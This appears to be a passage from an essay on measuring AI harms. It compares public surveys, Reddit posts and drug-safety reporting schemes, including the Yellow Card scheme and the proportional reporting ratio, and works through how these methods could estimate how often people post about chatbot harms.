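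Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that a reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Aviation separates the two, and the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. One study they cite estimated that American authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. When reporting is that complete, counts need little correction and trends in them are probably real.

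### Asking people who never post

A survey of randomly chosen people reaches those who experienced a harm but didn't mention it online. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 67% reported encountering an AI-related harm at least a few times. The most common were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%).

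The mix of harms on Reddit looks quite different. Of the harm posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, under 3% mention deepfakes, 11% concern financial harm and scams (job loss is the largest part of this category), and 45% concern user frustration. Part of the gap comes from the survey questions, since respondents chose from harms that the institutes had listed, and "encountering" a deepfake may mean only having seen one. But people also seldom write 50 words on Reddit about a fake video they scrolled past, so a count of posts will understate harms that affect many people slightly.

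A survey of a random sample will include few people who have experienced a rare harm, and false reports can outnumber the real ones. If 0.07% of people had experienced a psychotic episode involving a chatbot, a survey of 3,500 would include two or three of them. If 1% of respondents ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, there would be 35 false reports. The people in the worst state are also the least likely to answer a questionnaire.

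A survey could still estimate the share of people who post after noticing a harm, which researchers working with posts badly need. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 chatbot users, 300 have noticed a harmful answer, and 15 of those wrote about it publicly. Then $p_{\text{post}}$ is about 5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 8%, so each posted harm represents about 12 to 33 that people noticed. Asking agent users the same question every quarter would show whether they had become more willing to post. No published survey seems to have done this for AI.

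### What drug safety has learned about voluntary reports

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of suspected side effects for sixty years. The United Kingdom set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any side effect they suspect, without proving that the drug caused it. Most cases still go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

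Regulators therefore don't treat the number of reports as a rate. They look for combinations of a drug and a side effect that turn up more often than expected, using measures such as the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports about the drug that mention the side effect, $b$ is the number that do not, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for all other drugs. A high ratio is a reason to investigate. Regulators do this with patient records and prescription figures, which supply the missing denominator.

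The ratio would be easy to apply to AI. Suppose 60 of 2,000 complaints about one chatbot mention encouragement of delusions, compared with 200 of 20,000 about all the others. The ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot, and it stays the same if a filter removes half of the complaints about the first chatbot regardless of topic. If the filter removed mainly complaints about delusions, the ratio would fall. An outage could also lower it. If 4,000 more people complained that the chatbot was down, the 60 complaints would be 1% of 6,000 and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the chatbot was as dangerous as before.

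*Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Caster et al., 2018) tested how well social media can be used to detect drug safety problems. The study was part of a European project involving regulators, companies and universities. In their main test, the researchers tried to detect 200 safety problems that regulators later confirmed, using 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts written between 2012 and 2015. They ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports.

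| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a real problem above a false one | 47% to 53% | 64% to 69% |
| Real problems flagged before regulators had identified them, at best | 31 of 200 (16%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |

The ranking from social media was no better than chance. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad searches of this kind should not take resources away from other safety work. The ranking failed partly because the software of the time was poor at recognising side effects described in everyday language. Today's language models would do much better at this, but they could not supply the cases that patients never posted or the medical details that posts leave out.

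Voluntary reports of harm are worth collecting for AI for the same reasons as for medicines. Millions of people use the same product, serious harm is rare, and testing before release misses some of it. But most of the differences between the two make these reports less useful for AI. A drug keeps its formula for decades, while a company can change a chatbot overnight, so a report without a date and a model version may describe a product that no longer exists. Doctors often notice a side effect that the patient has missed, but no professional oversees a person's chatbot use. Drug regulators can also consult health records that the manufacturer does not control, whereas only the company that sells a chatbot has a full record of how people use it. However, reporting a side effect through the Yellow Card scheme doesn't gain anyone followers, so a similar form for AI harms would attract less exaggeration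 than public posts.

Medicines are also a poor model for harm to people who never used the product, such as the victims of deepfakes and cloned voices. Wei and Heim describe a closer parallel in pesticides, which can injure both farm workers and people far from the farm. American authorities hear about these injuries from poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals as well as from the workers. For AI, banks could report scams that used a cloned voice, schools could report fake nude images of pupils, and psychiatric wards could record whether a patient's delusions involved a chatbot.
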